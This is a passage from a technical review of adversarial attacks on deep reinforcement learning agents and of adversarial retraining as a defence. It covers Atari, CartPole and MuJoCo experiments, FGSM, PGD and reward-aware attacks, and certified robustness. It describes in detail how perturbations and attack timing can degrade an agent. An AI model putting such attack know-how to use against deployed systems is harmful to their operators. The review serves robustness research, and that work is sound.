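With a state-neutral adversary and uniform draws from the buffer, they state that this condition reduces to

$$P^{\text{clean}}_{i+1}(s) > p \quad \text{for every } s$$

and they interpret it as $p < 0.5$. In other words, clean experience has to outnumber attacked experience. They pointed out that this agrees with the Atari results, where agents recovered at 0.4 and failed at 0.8.

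### Why the limit does not follow

The trouble starts with the bias. The two weights in the formula add up to $P(s)$, the small chance of drawing this particular situation, when they should add up to 1. Let $q$ be the share of attacked transitions among those that begin with $s$. After rescaling, the bias is

$$q\,\gamma\left[V(\tilde{s}') - V(s')\right]$$

The error in the average target grows in proportion to $q$, with no jump at one half. In the earlier Pong example, the true next observation was worth 0.50 and the attacked one 0.30, so the average target is too low by 0.079 at $q = 0.4$, by 0.099 at 0.5 and by 0.119 at 0.6. Because DQN training minimises squared error, the network learns the average of its targets, and each attacked transition pulls the estimate a little further off. If training minimised *absolute* error instead, the best prediction would be the median, which would switch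 to the attacked value once more than half the transitions were attacked.

The formula also shows how an agent could recover at a high attack rate. If the network learned to give the attacked frame the same value as the clean one, the bracket and the bias would both be zero, even at $q = 1$. Retraining is supposed to teach the network to do this. The share of attacked transitions affects how much the difference in values matters, not whether the network can learn to remove it.

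The condition that clean draws must become more frequent fails at every attack rate above zero, including the two at which the agents recovered, unless the agent visits a situation more often than before. In these experiments the attack begins when the buffer is full of clean transitions, so the clean share can only fall until the program has overwritten the whole buffer, after which it stays roughly constant.

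The condition also does not reduce to the one involving $p$. The first compares the current frequency of clean draws with their frequency one iteration earlier, while the second compares it with the attack probability. Taken literally, the second condition is impossible to satisfy in any realistic game. The chances of drawing all the different situations add up to at most 1, so at $p = 0.2$ fewer than five situations could each have a chance above 0.2. Getting $p < 0.5$ requires replacing the chance of drawing one particular situation with the clean share of the entire buffer, roughly $1 - p$. The requirement $1 - p > p$ then gives one half, but using it assumes that the agent needs a clean majority.

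Under a majority rule, the limit on $p$ would still be uncertain because it depends on what counts as clean. If only the next observation matters, the clean share is $1 - p$. If the agent stores whatever it sees, as Behzadan and Munir's agents probably did, the share of completely clean transitions is only $(1-p)^2$, which is a majority only when $p$ is below about 0.29. Yet agents recovered at $p = 0.4$, where only 36% of transitions would be completely clean.

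The assumption that every attack succeeds is also a problem. Behzadan and Munir found in January 2017 that FGSM succeeded less often against a DQN as training went on. If an attack changes the action only 60% of the time, an attack rate of 0.8 produces a changed action on 48% of frames, which is below the supposed limit. (A failed attack can still do harm by altering the value that enters the target.) The larger problem is that the assumption almost rules out the recovery it was meant to explain. If attacks always worked, an agent at $p = 0.4$ would take an action it didn't prefer on 40% of frames, however long it trained. A recovering score means that the attack has begun to fail more often, or that the agent has learned to stay in positions where mistakes do little harm.

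There might still be a real threshold, because false targets can distort the values and distorted values can make the agent easier to attack. This feedback loop could have a tipping point, but the derivation doesn't model the loop, and the tipping point could depend on the game, the perturbation budget and the size of the network. The Atari experiments included no attack rate between 0.4 and 0.8, so they are compatible with a threshold anywhere in that range, or with no threshold if recovery just takes longer as $p$ rises.

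### The CartPole runs

Behzadan and Hsu tested their argument on CartPole, a small control task where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent sees four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the velocity of the pole's tip. It earns one point per step for up to 500 steps, and the episode ends early if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart strays too far. The attack again began after the DQN had converged. They described the attack as non-targeted but did not give its method or budget.

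These runs used the same four attack rates as the Atari study, so they also leave the range between 0.4 and 0.8 untested. The agent again recovered fairly quickly at 0.2 and 0.4, and did not recover within the observed period at 0.8 and 1.0.

The new finding was an early peak in the score at 0.8 and 1.0, which disappeared about 50,000 steps after the attack began. The replay buffer held 50,000 transitions. Behzadan and Hsu concluded that clean transitions from before the attack had kept the agent going until the program overwrote them. Simple arithmetic gives the share of attacked observations in such a buffer:

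| Steps since the attack began | $p = 0.4$ | $p = 0.8$ | $p = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 25,000 | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 50,000 and later | 40% | 80% | 100% |

After 25,000 steps, the buffer at $p = 0.8$ has the same mix of clean and attacked observations as the buffer of the agent that recovered at $p = 0.4$. An early peak is therefore expected if the mix matters, and the timing of its end makes this the best evidence that replayed clean experience protects an agent. The timing is not evidence that recovery requires attacked observations to stay below half the buffer. They become the majority after about 31,000 steps at $p = 0.8$ and 25,000 at $p = 1.0$, but the peaks faded at around 50,000. This comparison is approximate because learning lags behind the contents of the buffer.

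The settings listed for the CartPole DQN also include prioritised replay, which samples transitions with large errors more often, whereas the derivation assumes uniform sampling. If the attack runs used these settings, the network probably trained on a higher proportion of attacked transitions than the buffer contained, because attacked transitions tend to have larger errors.

CartPole is also an odd environment for studying FGSM. Against an Atari agent, FGSM can add up small effects from more than 28,000 inputs, but a CartPole agent has only four inputs, or a few times that if it sees several recent observations. If a threshold appeared in both settings, it would have to come from the training process rather than from how the attack works on images. That would be an interesting result, but establishing it would require testing attack rates that are closer together.

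### Later evidence on the threshold

Yang, Hung and colleagues (2021) came closest to a replication in *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*. They trained DQNs on a version of CartPole with a target score of 195 while random interference affected between 0% and 50% of observations, and also tested them under interference. The interference took the form of random noise, FGSM perturbations, blacked-out observations or frozen observations that repeated the previous reading. The agents trained from scratch for at most 400 episodes, so they had no earlier skill to recover.

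| Share of observations disturbed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of a plain DQN | 195.1 | 115.0 | 68.9 | 32.3 | 22.8 | 19.1 |

These scores are averages over all four kinds of interference. With FGSM alone, at 20%, the average over 20 runs was 42.5. The overall averages fell most between 0% and 10% disturbed frames, and by 40% they were too low to fall much further. A clean majority of frames was therefore not enough for a DQN to learn well.

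The comparison has weaknesses. A blackout destroys information, whereas a small FGSM perturbation preserves nearly all of it. The agents also saw the last four observations together, so at a disturbance rate of 20%, about 59% of their inputs contained at least one disturbed observation. A defender of the majority rule could therefore argue that the agents had crossed the limit. But at 10%, when about two thirds of inputs were completely clean, the average score had already fallen by 80 points.

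Yang and colleagues also trained a modified DQN, the causal inference Q-network (CIQ), using labels that marked each observation as disturbed or clean. At test time, CIQ had to infer these labels. It kept the full score up to 30% interference, and scored 168.2 at 40% and 113.1 at 50%. How much interference an agent can tolerate therefore depends heavily on its training, so a universal limit on $p$ is unlikely.

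Other algorithms have coped with an attack on every observation. Kos and Song's A3C agent did so on Pong in 2017, but it doesn't learn from a replay buffer. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) is a more telling case because its off-policy method does. The method used an attack rate of 100% when training a controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. As in Zhang and colleagues' equation, its target uses the true-state value of the action chosen from the perturbed observation. The attack can therefore mislead the controller without falsifying the value of the true state. This fits the view that a high attack rate harms training largely through false targets.

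None of these studies repeated the Atari experiment at attack rates between 0.4 and 0.8. Zhang and colleagues later trained an Atari baseline with half its frames under attack, which is the proposed limit, but they used it to test resistance to PGD, not recovery during training. The attack rate at which Behzadan and Munir's agents would have stopped recovering is still unknown.

### Adversarially guided exploration

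Behzadan and Hsu also wanted to make retraining cheaper. Existing methods attack every situation with equal probability, which they called "blanket perturbation", although a mistake costs far more in some situations than in others. Their alternative, *adversarially guided exploration* (AGE), changes how the agent chooses its exploratory actions. It gives each action $a$ in situation $s$ a weight, the action's *adversarial significance*:

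$$\zeta(s,a) = \frac{\exp\left(\left[\max_{b} Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)\right]/\varepsilon\right)}{\sum_{c} \exp\left(\left[\max_{b} Q(s,b) - Q(s,c)\right]/\varepsilon\right)}$$

Here ε is the exploration rate, which falls during training. The numerator is large when $a$ is much worse than the best action. Since $\max_b Q(s,b)$ is the same in every term, it cancels out and leaves

$$\zeta(s,a) = \frac{e^{-Q(s,a)/\varepsilon}}{\sum_{c} e^{-Q(s,c)/\varepsilon}}$$

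This is Boltzmann exploration, a standard method, with the sign reversed so that it favours actions with low values instead of high ones. Suppose pushing left is worth 50.0 and pushing right 49.5. Pushing right then gets a weight of 62% when ε is 1, 99.3% when ε is 0.1, and virtually 100% when ε is 0.02, the final exploration rate in the CartPole settings. Late in training, the agent therefore rarely explores, but when it does, it almost always takes the action with the lowest estimated value.

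The formula only partly achieves the stated aim. If two actions are almost equally good, AGE chooses between them nearly at random, and if one is disastrous, it tends to choose that one. But the weights for each situation add up to 1, so they don't by themselves make exploration more frequent in the situations where a mistake does the most harm.

AGE also doesn't need to compute a perturbation. The agent makes a deliberate mistake while receiving the true observation, so AGE, like an attack that affects only the choice of action, gives the agent no practice with false observations.

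Behzadan and Hsu evaluated AGE with a learned adversary from their companion paper, *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (2019). The adversary, also a DQN, chooses at each step whether to leave the agent alone or force it to take its lowest-valued action. It loses one point each time it forces an action, and at the end of the episode it receives the maximum score minus the agent's score.

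The companion paper redefines resilience and robustness for agents that have finished training. *Test-time resilience* is the smallest number of perturbations that causes the greatest possible loss, and *test-time robustness* is the greatest loss that a fixed number of perturbations can cause. An agent can be more resilient in this sense without having recovered from anything. These definitions were an attempt to address the 2018 survey's criticism that the field's metrics were ad hoc and hard to compare.

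Against an ordinary CartPole DQN, the adversary intervened 6.95 times per episode on average and cut the score by 491 points out of a possible 500. The pole therefore fell after about nine steps, and the adversary had dictated the action on most of them. The adversary needed 8.71 interventions against an agent trained with A2C (a synchronous relative of A3C) and 7.72 against one trained with PPO. The agents differed more when the adversary could intervene only five times. The DQN then lost 462.5 points, the PPO agent 268.2 and the A2C agent 224.

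Behzadan and Hsu then trained this kind of adversary against a DQN that had used AGE. After the same number of iterations, the adversary did less damage and needed more interventions than it had against an ordinary DQN. Its training had not converged after 100,000 iterations, whereas training against the ordinary DQN converged after about 90,000. They concluded that AGE makes agents more resilient.

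The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one small task with two actions, and Behzadan and Hsu reported the AGE results as training curves, without final scores or repeated runs. Tests against an adversary that hasn't finished learning don't show the most damage it could do, and the two cut-off points are only about 10,000 iterations apart. In CartPole, a few wrong pushes near the start will topple the pole whatever the agent has learned, so a fully trained adversary might have done almost as much damage to the AGE agent.

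Behzadan and Hsu also reported that AGE needed far fewer training samples than adversarial retraining did in its best case. But they compared two different tasks. The AGE agent was learning CartPole, apparently with no attack in progress, while the DQN had already converged and was recovering under attack. They also did not test the retrained DQN against the learned adversary.

The test also closely resembles the training. AGE has the agent practise its lowest-valued actions, and the adversary then forces those same actions directly, on the assumption that its perturbations would always succeed. The agent never has to interpret a false observation, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether AGE would help against FGSM.

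## Whether the resistance carries over to other attacks

Behzadan and Munir tested their retrained DQNs only with FGSM, the attack they had used in training. A real attacker could choose a different attack, so retraining is useful as a defence only if the resistance carries over to other perturbation sizes, other attack methods and other situations in the game.

An adversarially trained agent can resist attacks under some new conditions and fail under others. Suppose a Pong agent has trained under FGSM with a budget of 0.001. A larger budget moves the same pixels further in the same directions, so the perturbations may still resemble those used in training. PGD can find a different pattern of changes. Even a pattern similar to those used in training may fool the agent when the ball and paddle are in positions that rarely came up in training.

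### Larger and smaller perturbations

In May 2017, Kos and Song tested other perturbation sizes on an A3C agent that played Pong from single greyscale frames of 42×42 pixels. Before retraining, random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent, but noise of up to 0.05 severely degraded its play. FGSM perturbations did similar damage at much smaller sizes.

Kos and Song retrained the agent on either random noise (up to 0.05 or 0.1) or FGSM perturbations (0.001 or 0.005), then attacked each retrained version with FGSM at 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. The agents resisted these attacks if the noise or perturbation used in retraining had been strong enough, and they also resisted FGSM at budgets much larger or smaller than the one they had trained on. Retraining on FGSM seemed to work better than retraining on noise. The results, which Kos and Song called preliminary, rest on plotted scores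 from a single game.

It may seem odd that noise helped at all, since Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training on noise gave digit classifiers almost no protection. But their noise was the same size as the attack, whereas Kos and Song's was up to 100 times larger. A rough linear estimate shows why this matters. Let the weights for two actions differ by $w$ per pixel on average. FGSM at 0.001 then shifts the gap between the actions by

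$$1{,}764 \times 0.001 \times w \approx 1.8w$$

Noise drawn evenly between 0 and 0.1 typically deviates from its average by 0.029 per pixel. Because random deviations mostly cancel, they typically shift the gap by only

$$\sqrt{1{,}764} \times 0.029 \times w \approx 1.2w$$

The strongest noise therefore disturbs the agent's choice about as much as the weakest FGSM attack, so an agent that learns to cope with one might well cope with the other. The estimate gives no reason to expect protection against FGSM at 0.01, which shifts the gap ten times as far.

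The resistance to untrained budgets is a narrower result than it sounds. FGSM takes its direction from the gradient at the original frame, whatever the budget, so for any given frame the three test budgets produce three points on one straight line. An agent that copes with all three may still be vulnerable in every other direction, and a frame of 1,764 pixels has a great many. Kos and Song's result is evidence that the agents had not merely memorised one perturbation size, but not that they would resist perturbations in other directions.

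### The action maps after retraining

Kos and Song also looked in one of those other directions by mapping the actions the agent chose around a single Pong frame. One axis followed the FGSM perturbation, and the other a random direction perpendicular to it. At each point they sampled the agent's action seven times and coloured the point by the most common one.

The map of the original agent was already fragmented, and the maps of the retrained agents looked more so. If retraining had made the agent's choices more stable, the map should have shown a large area of one colour around the original frame. Several of Pong's six actions do the same thing, which could explain some of the fragmentation, but the maps remained fragmented when Kos and Song redrew them with only three outcomes (up, down and no movement). The agent retrained on FGSM had also changed its choice on the unaltered frame, from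 moving down to staying still.

The maps are weak evidence on their own, since they show only one frame and two of 1,764 directions. Sampling also adds some noise. If the agent chooses "up" with probability 0.6 and "down" with probability 0.4, "down" will be the most common of seven samples about 29% of the time. A map could therefore look fragmented even if the probabilities changed smoothly, especially on a frame where the choice hardly matters.

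An agent could have a fragmented map and still score well under FGSM for two reasons. Retraining may have changed the network so that the gradient at the original frame no longer leads to a harmful perturbation, although harmful ones still exist nearby. Mądry and colleagues had seen a similar failure in classifiers trained against FGSM. Or the attack may still change many actions, but the agent may have learned to recover from the mistakes. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish either case from real stability.

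Kos and Song warned that their retrained agents might still be vulnerable to attacks that search for a perturbation by optimisation, but they expected such attacks to be too slow to use during play. This slowness may protect an agent from some attackers, but slow attacks still belong in a test because a developer can pause the game between frames. PGD isn't especially slow either, since ten steps take roughly ten times as much gradient computation as FGSM.

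### Other situations in the game

The early retraining studies did not measure resistance separately for different positions of the ball and paddle, but Kos and Song's attacks on the original agent suggest that the timing of an attack matters a great deal. With a budget of 0.001, attacking only every tenth frame did little damage. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between was as effective as computing one for every frame. A perturbation can therefore work across a series of similar frames, which probably also makes it easier to learn from.

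Kos and Song then attacked only when the agent's value estimate was above 1.4, a sign that it was about to win a point. This perturbed about 120 frames per game, almost the same as the 125 in the attack on every tenth frame, but did far more damage. Retraining with a fixed attack probability doesn't give the agent extra practice at these moments. A test that perturbs frames at random times could also overstate how safe an agent is against an attacker who chooses when to attack. Kos and Song did not report using the timed attack on their retrained agents.

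Later work measured how resistance varies from one frame to the next. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, developed a way to certify an agent's choice of action against every perturbation up to a certain size, whichever method the attacker uses. They add random noise to many copies of an observation, average the network's values over the copies, and let the agent take the action with the highest average. Averaging limits how quickly the values can change with the input, and this gives a certified radius:

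$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the averaged values of the best two actions, rescaled from the network's range to [0, 1], and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. No perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below $r$ can change the action.

Wu and colleagues applied this certification to nine training methods, including adversarial training after Behzadan and Munir, on two Atari games, a driving task and CartPole. In Pong, the certified radius rose and fell periodically during play, presumably as the ball travelled back and forth. Resistance on one frame is therefore poor evidence of resistance on another. How well a method did also depended on the game.

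The certificates apply to an agent that averages over noisy copies, not to the original agent, and their radii can be very short. For example, if σ is 0.1, $q_1$ is 0.6 and $q_2$ is 0.5, the radius is about 0.013. An FGSM perturbation of one brightness step on a standard DQN's 28,224 inputs has a length of about 0.66, roughly fifty times the radius. The certificate doesn't rule out a successful attack of that length, though this doesn't prove that one exists.

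### The claim of "1:N" immunity

In *Gradient Band-based Adversarial Training for Generalized Attack Immunity of A3C Path Finding*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2018) reported that retraining an A3C agent on one adversarial example made it immune to nearly all the others, which they called "1:N" attack immunity. However, they tested something quite different from an attack on observations.

Chen and colleagues' agent had to cross a grid from start to goal, knowing only its immediate surroundings. The attack added a wall across the strip where the agent's value estimates rose fastest. The wall left a way round, but the original agent often got stuck or took far too long. Chen and colleagues retrained the agent with one such wall, then tested it with every other wall that had defeated the original agent on the same map. They repeated this on 1,000 maps of each of ten sizes. On average, the retrained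 agent coped with 98.64% of the walls on 10×10 maps and 93.89% on 100×100 maps. They gave 93.89% as the lowest result, but their table lists 93.02% for 70×70 maps.

The agent's observations were all true, because the wall was there. The experiment therefore resembles Pattanaik and colleagues' tests with a heavier cart more than Kos and Song's tests with altered pixels. The attacks also varied little, because every wall came from the same generator, which could place at most 18 on a 10×10 map and 198 on a 100×100 map. The generator used the original agent's value estimates, so an attacker who recomputed the strip for the retrained agent might have found new walls that worked.

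In the experiment, training with one wall helped the agent get round similar walls elsewhere on the same map, which is a narrow form of transfer. The single-wall method's main advantage was speed. It took about 1,500 seconds on the largest maps, compared with about 32,000 for ordinary adversarial training with many walls, which protected the agent slightly better overall (96.54% against 95.50%).

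### A stronger attack on four Atari games

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested an adversarially trained DQN against a different attack method. Following Behzadan and Munir, they trained it with half its frames under attack. They then perturbed its observations, and those of an undefended DQN, with ten-step PGD at a budget of 1/255. The table gives the average scores over 50 games.

| Game | Undefended DQN, clean | Undefended DQN, attacked | Adversarially trained DQN, clean | Adversarially trained DQN, attacked |
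|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 10.1 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,308.4 | 56.4 | 1,126.0 | 9.4 |
| RoadRunner | 45,534 | 0.0 | 22,944 | 14.0 |

Adversarial training lowered the clean score in every game. In Pong, it fell to 10.1. A Pong game ends when one side has 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so the agent won by about 21 to 11 on average instead of 21 to 0. The clean score fell by 14% in BankHeist, 25% in Freeway and 50% in RoadRunner.

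In return, the agent gained practically nothing under attack. Its 14 points in RoadRunner were less than a thousandth of its clean score, and in BankHeist it did worse than the undefended agent. In Pong and Freeway, both agents got the lowest possible score, so these games can't show whether training helped a little. Testing at smaller attack budgets would have shown whether the trained agent resisted any better than the undefended one.

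The PGD attack used the same softmax loss as FGSM and typically moved each pixel by a tenth of the budget at every step. With steps this small, a pixel reaches the full budget only if the attack moves it in the same direction at all ten steps. If the network were linear, the direction would never change and PGD would produce exactly the FGSM perturbation.

More attack steps made little difference to the undefended agents. *SA-DQN*, the code Zhang and colleagues released, includes scores for a 50-step version of the attack. The BankHeist score fell from 56.4 with ten steps to 31.0 with 50, and scores in the other three games were already at the minimum after ten.

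### From −21 to −5 on Pong

These results seem to contradict Behzadan and Munir's finding that retraining made DQNs more robust. Zhang and colleagues estimated from the plot in the earlier study that the agent's Pong score under attack rose from −21 to about −5. This was a large improvement, but the agent still lost by roughly 21 to 16. In Zhang and colleagues' own test, the adversarially trained agent stayed at −21.

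The attack method might explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues regard FGSM as a weak attack. If retraining made the agents resistant only to the perturbations that FGSM finds, PGD could still work against them. The perturbation budget can't explain the difference, because Behzadan and Munir's 0.004 is almost the same as 1/255.

On an undefended DQN, however, the two methods are closer in strength than the terms "weak" and "strong" suggest. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) compared them on four Atari games. They limited each perturbation's overall length instead of the change to each pixel, and averaged the scores over five episodes. The first two attacks in the table below try to move the agent away from its preferred action.

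| Attack on an undefended DQN | Pong | Qbert | Space Invaders | BeamRider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 9,402.1 | 509.0 | 2,251.5 |
| FGSM | −20.6 | 275.0 | 79.5 | 189.2 |
| Ten-step PGD | −21.0 | 210.0 | 171.8 | 211.2 |
| Two-stage attack with ten-step PGD | −21.0 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

On Pong, FGSM was almost as damaging as PGD. On Space Invaders and BeamRider, the agent's average score was higher under PGD than under FGSM. This can happen because neither method takes the reward into account. PGD is better at finding a perturbation that changes the agent's action, but the new action need not be worse than the one FGSM leads to.

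The two-stage attack does take the reward into account. Qiaoben and colleagues first trained a separate agent to score as badly as possible, then used PGD to make the victim imitate it. This attack was far more damaging on the three games where the others had left the DQN with some points, so the attacker's objective can matter more than the number of steps. An agent that survives the usual PGD attack could still fail against this stronger one. Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained DQN failed even against the usual attack.

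Part of the gap on Pong must come from differences in training, because the agents' scores also differed on clean frames, which a test-time attack can't affect. Behzadan and Munir's recovered agents had kept nearly all their skill on clean frames, whereas the adversarially trained agent in the 2020 study had lost about half its winning margin.

Several differences between the studies may explain their different results. Behzadan and Munir started from agents at or near their best and kept training them, while Zhang and colleagues limited all training to 6 million frames. Zhang and colleagues also used an attack rate of 0.5, higher than the rates at which Behzadan and Munir's agents had recovered. Behzadan and Munir used the 2015 DQN with four stacked frames. Zhang and colleagues used double DQN, prioritised replay and a network with separate branches for the value of a situation and the advantage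 of each action, and gave it one frame at a time. The attack may also have entered the learning loop at a different point.

Two tests that neither study reported could have separated these explanations. Attacking the 2020 baseline with FGSM would have shown whether it had learned to resist even the weaker method, and attacking the 2017 agents with PGD would have shown whether their gain depended on FGSM.

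### How fair the baseline was

In some respects the comparison was fair. Zhang and colleagues gave all the DQNs they trained the same number of frames and attacked them with the same budget. It was also possible to resist the attack within these limits, since the agent trained with their own method kept a perfect score on Pong under it.

Zhang and colleagues trained for only 6 million frames because training was computationally demanding, while DQN studies on Atari more often use 20 million. *SA-DQN* describes its DQN as "mostly a proof of concept". An undefended agent could still master Pong in 6 million frames, but learning to resist an attack as well is harder, so the short schedule probably hurt the baseline more than it hurt the undefended DQN.

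The tuning may also have been uneven. For their own method, Zhang and colleagues tried three strengths of the added penalty. They trained without the penalty for the first 1.5 million steps, gradually increased the perturbation budget over the next 4 million, and kept it at full size for the last 500,000. On RoadRunner they refreshed the target network every 32,000 steps instead of every 2,000, because this helped the agent converge in the short time available. The paper gives no corresponding settings for the adversarially trained baseline. That baseline lost half its clean score on RoadRunner, where updating the target network less often might have helped it too.

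The paper also doesn't name the attack used to train the baseline. If it was FGSM, the baseline's collapse under PGD could mean that its resistance didn't carry over to a new attack. If it was PGD, the baseline failed against the attack it was trained on, and the experiment doesn't test transfer. The reported spread in scores doesn't show how reliable the baseline is either, because it measures variation between games, not between separately trained agents.

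The results are good evidence that adding attacked frames to a short, standard DQN training run doesn't protect the agent, but weaker evidence about longer retraining from an agent that already plays well. The released code includes separate configuration files for the baseline, so other researchers can check its settings and train it longer.

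## Retraining controllers for simulated robots

In 2017, two groups used adversarial retraining on simulated robots. They mainly wanted controllers that would still work on a machine whose mass, friction or dimensions differed from the simulator's, and both reported gains. But neither paper reports how a retrained controller performed when an attacker altered its observations. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested this on their own controllers, which they had trained under attack. Most gained little or no robustness, and some could hardly move even without an attack.

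### Changed physics and false readings

Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, used a standard model of a physical system:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t; \mu) + \nu, \qquad o_t = g(s_t) + \omega$$

Here $f$ is the physics, $g$ is the sensors, and μ is the physical parameters, such as mass and friction. Mandlekar and colleagues call a change to μ *dynamics noise*. *Process noise* ν moves the robot, while *observation noise* ω changes only the sensor readings.

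Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. If its torso is heavier than it was in training, or if something shoves it, it leans further than usual, but the controller's readings show the lean correctly and it can respond. If an attacker alters the readings instead, the controller corrects a lean that doesn't exist, and the next false reading can hide the effect of that correction.

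Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, also point out a formal difference. If the attacker follows a fixed rule for applying forces to the robot, the controller faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with different physics. If the fixed rule alters observations instead, the problem becomes *partially observable* because the same reading can come from several true states, so the best action may also depend on earlier readings. The term "robust reinforcement learning" covers both problems, so it is easy to mistake results on one for results on the other.

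Leaving a margin for error should help against both false readings and changed physics. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The wide bridge is the better choice in fog, and presumably also in a strong wind. A margin for error helps much less if a slight change in a reading greatly changes the network's output, which is the weakness that gradient-based attacks exploit.

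Tests that change mass and friction can also be too easy. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained controllers while a second agent disturbed the robot. These controllers scored well above the baseline for most combinations of mass and friction. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) tested changed physics and attacked observations separately. It used much larger changes in mass and friction than earlier work because ordinary controllers already coped with the smaller ones.

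### Three places to perturb a robot

Mandlekar and colleagues called their method ARPL. They used TRPO to train controllers on four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In Inverted Pendulum the controller has to balance a pole, and in Half Cheetah, Hopper and Walker it has to move a robot to the right as fast as possible. The controllers received joint angles and velocities instead of images, and their networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units.

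The perturbation was

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \nabla_s \lVert m(s) \rVert^2$$

where $m(s)$ is the average action the policy chooses in state $s$. It pushes the controller towards larger actions, which can make a robot unstable. It also keeps the full gradient, whereas FGSM keeps only the sign. A step of the same size for every input makes sense for pixels, which all share one scale, but not for a list that mixes angles with velocities. Zhang and colleagues later described this attack as FGSM-based, which is not quite right.

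One consequence is that ε is not a perturbation budget. By the chain rule,

$$\delta = 2\varepsilon \, J(s)^{\top} m(s)$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the action with respect to the inputs. The size of the perturbation therefore depends on the controller, and one that uses small forces tends to receive small perturbations.

Mandlekar and colleagues could add this perturbation to the robot's true state, its observations or its physical parameters. To perturb the parameters, the program first drew random values between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal ones, then shifted them along the gradient. Computing that gradient requires the network to take mass and friction as extra inputs, which they acknowledged are not usually available in the real world. For comparison, they trained other controllers on random perturbations.

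Over 2,000 training iterations, they gradually raised the chance of a perturbation at each step from 0 to 0.1 for process noise and from 0 to 0.5 for dynamics noise, updating it every 200 iterations. They found the gradual increase necessary for the policies to converge. Behzadan and Munir, by contrast, had switched on their Atari attacks at the full rate once the agent played well. Gradual schedules are still in use. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) combines attacked observations with a penalty on changes in the policy's output under attack. The penalty stays at zero for the first part of training and is then phased in.

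Even with the gradual increase, results varied so much that Mandlekar and colleagues trained 15 controllers of each type and kept the one with the best learning curve. Their comparisons therefore reflect the method's good runs, and a developer who trains only one controller should expect worse results.

### What ARPL improved

The paper omits its results for observation noise for lack of space. The results it does report concern actual changes to the robot, although it also lists better resistance to changed observations among its contributions. Mandlekar and colleagues blur this distinction when they cite noisy sensors to justify random process noise, because sensor noise would be observation noise in their own model.

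On Inverted Pendulum, all the controllers performed perfectly without perturbations, but the ordinary one was highly sensitive to process noise. The controller trained on adversarial process noise did best against that noise at the frequencies used in training, but at higher frequencies the controller trained on random noise did better. The adversarially trained controller handled random noise at every frequency, while the randomly trained one got worse as the noise became more frequent.

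Training with either random or adversarial dynamics noise helped on Inverted Pendulum and Walker. Mandlekar and colleagues also varied mass and friction, averaging the scores over 100 runs for each combination. Ordinary controllers got worse as the physics moved away from normal, while both kinds of retrained controller did much better. The adversarially trained controllers generally scored higher than the randomly trained ones, but Mandlekar and colleagues were not sure that using the gradient had helped substantially. The small difference is not very surprising, since adversarial dynamics noise starts with the same random draw and then adds a shift.

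They also looked for an explanation in control theory. For a linear system $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, with state $x$ and control $u$, the *distance to uncontrollability* is the smallest change to the system that leaves some states out of the controller's reach:

$$d = \min_{\lambda} \, \sigma_{\min}\left([A - \lambda I, \; B]\right)$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. A known lower bound on $d$ falls as the total control effort of the optimal controller rises. Mandlekar and colleagues took this as a guideline: controllers that use less effort should be more robust. They measured effort as the mean squared size of the actions, with normal physics, for the controllers trained on dynamics noise.

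| Training | Hopper | Half Cheetah | Walker | Inverted Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.152 | 5.613 | 15.162 | 1.413 |
| Random perturbations | 2.637 | 4.492 | 9.247 | 0.028 |
| Adversarial perturbations | 4.608 | 5.903 | 8.749 | 0.015 |

The guideline fits Inverted Pendulum and Walker but not the other two tasks, as Mandlekar and colleagues noted. On Hopper, the adversarially trained controller used more than twice as much effort as the ordinary one. The theory also supports the guideline less than it might seem to, because the distance to uncontrollability, $d$, depends only on $A$ and $B$, which describe the robot. Two controllers for the same robot therefore have the same $d$, however much effort they use.

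On the pendulum task, the adversarially trained controller's actions were about ten times smaller than the ordinary controller's (the square root of 1.413/0.015 is 9.7). Since the perturbation is proportional to the action, an attack computed on the retrained controller was probably much weaker too, which may account for part of its apparent resistance to adversarial noise. This can't explain its resistance to random changes in mass and friction, which do not depend on the controller.

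### Aiming at the worst action

Pattanaik and colleagues criticised Mandlekar and colleagues for comparing only the best controllers and for using an attack that favours large actions. They proposed instead an attack that aims for the action with the lowest estimated value.

Whereas Huang and colleagues' attack makes the preferred action less likely, Pattanaik and colleagues made the worst action $a_w$ more likely by lowering

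$$J_w = -\log p(a_w \mid x)$$

The difference matters when an agent has three or more actions. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and the agent can push left, push right or coast. If pushing right is worth −50, coasting −51 and pushing left −60, an attack on the preferred action may only make the agent coast, which loses 1, whereas pushing left would lose 10.

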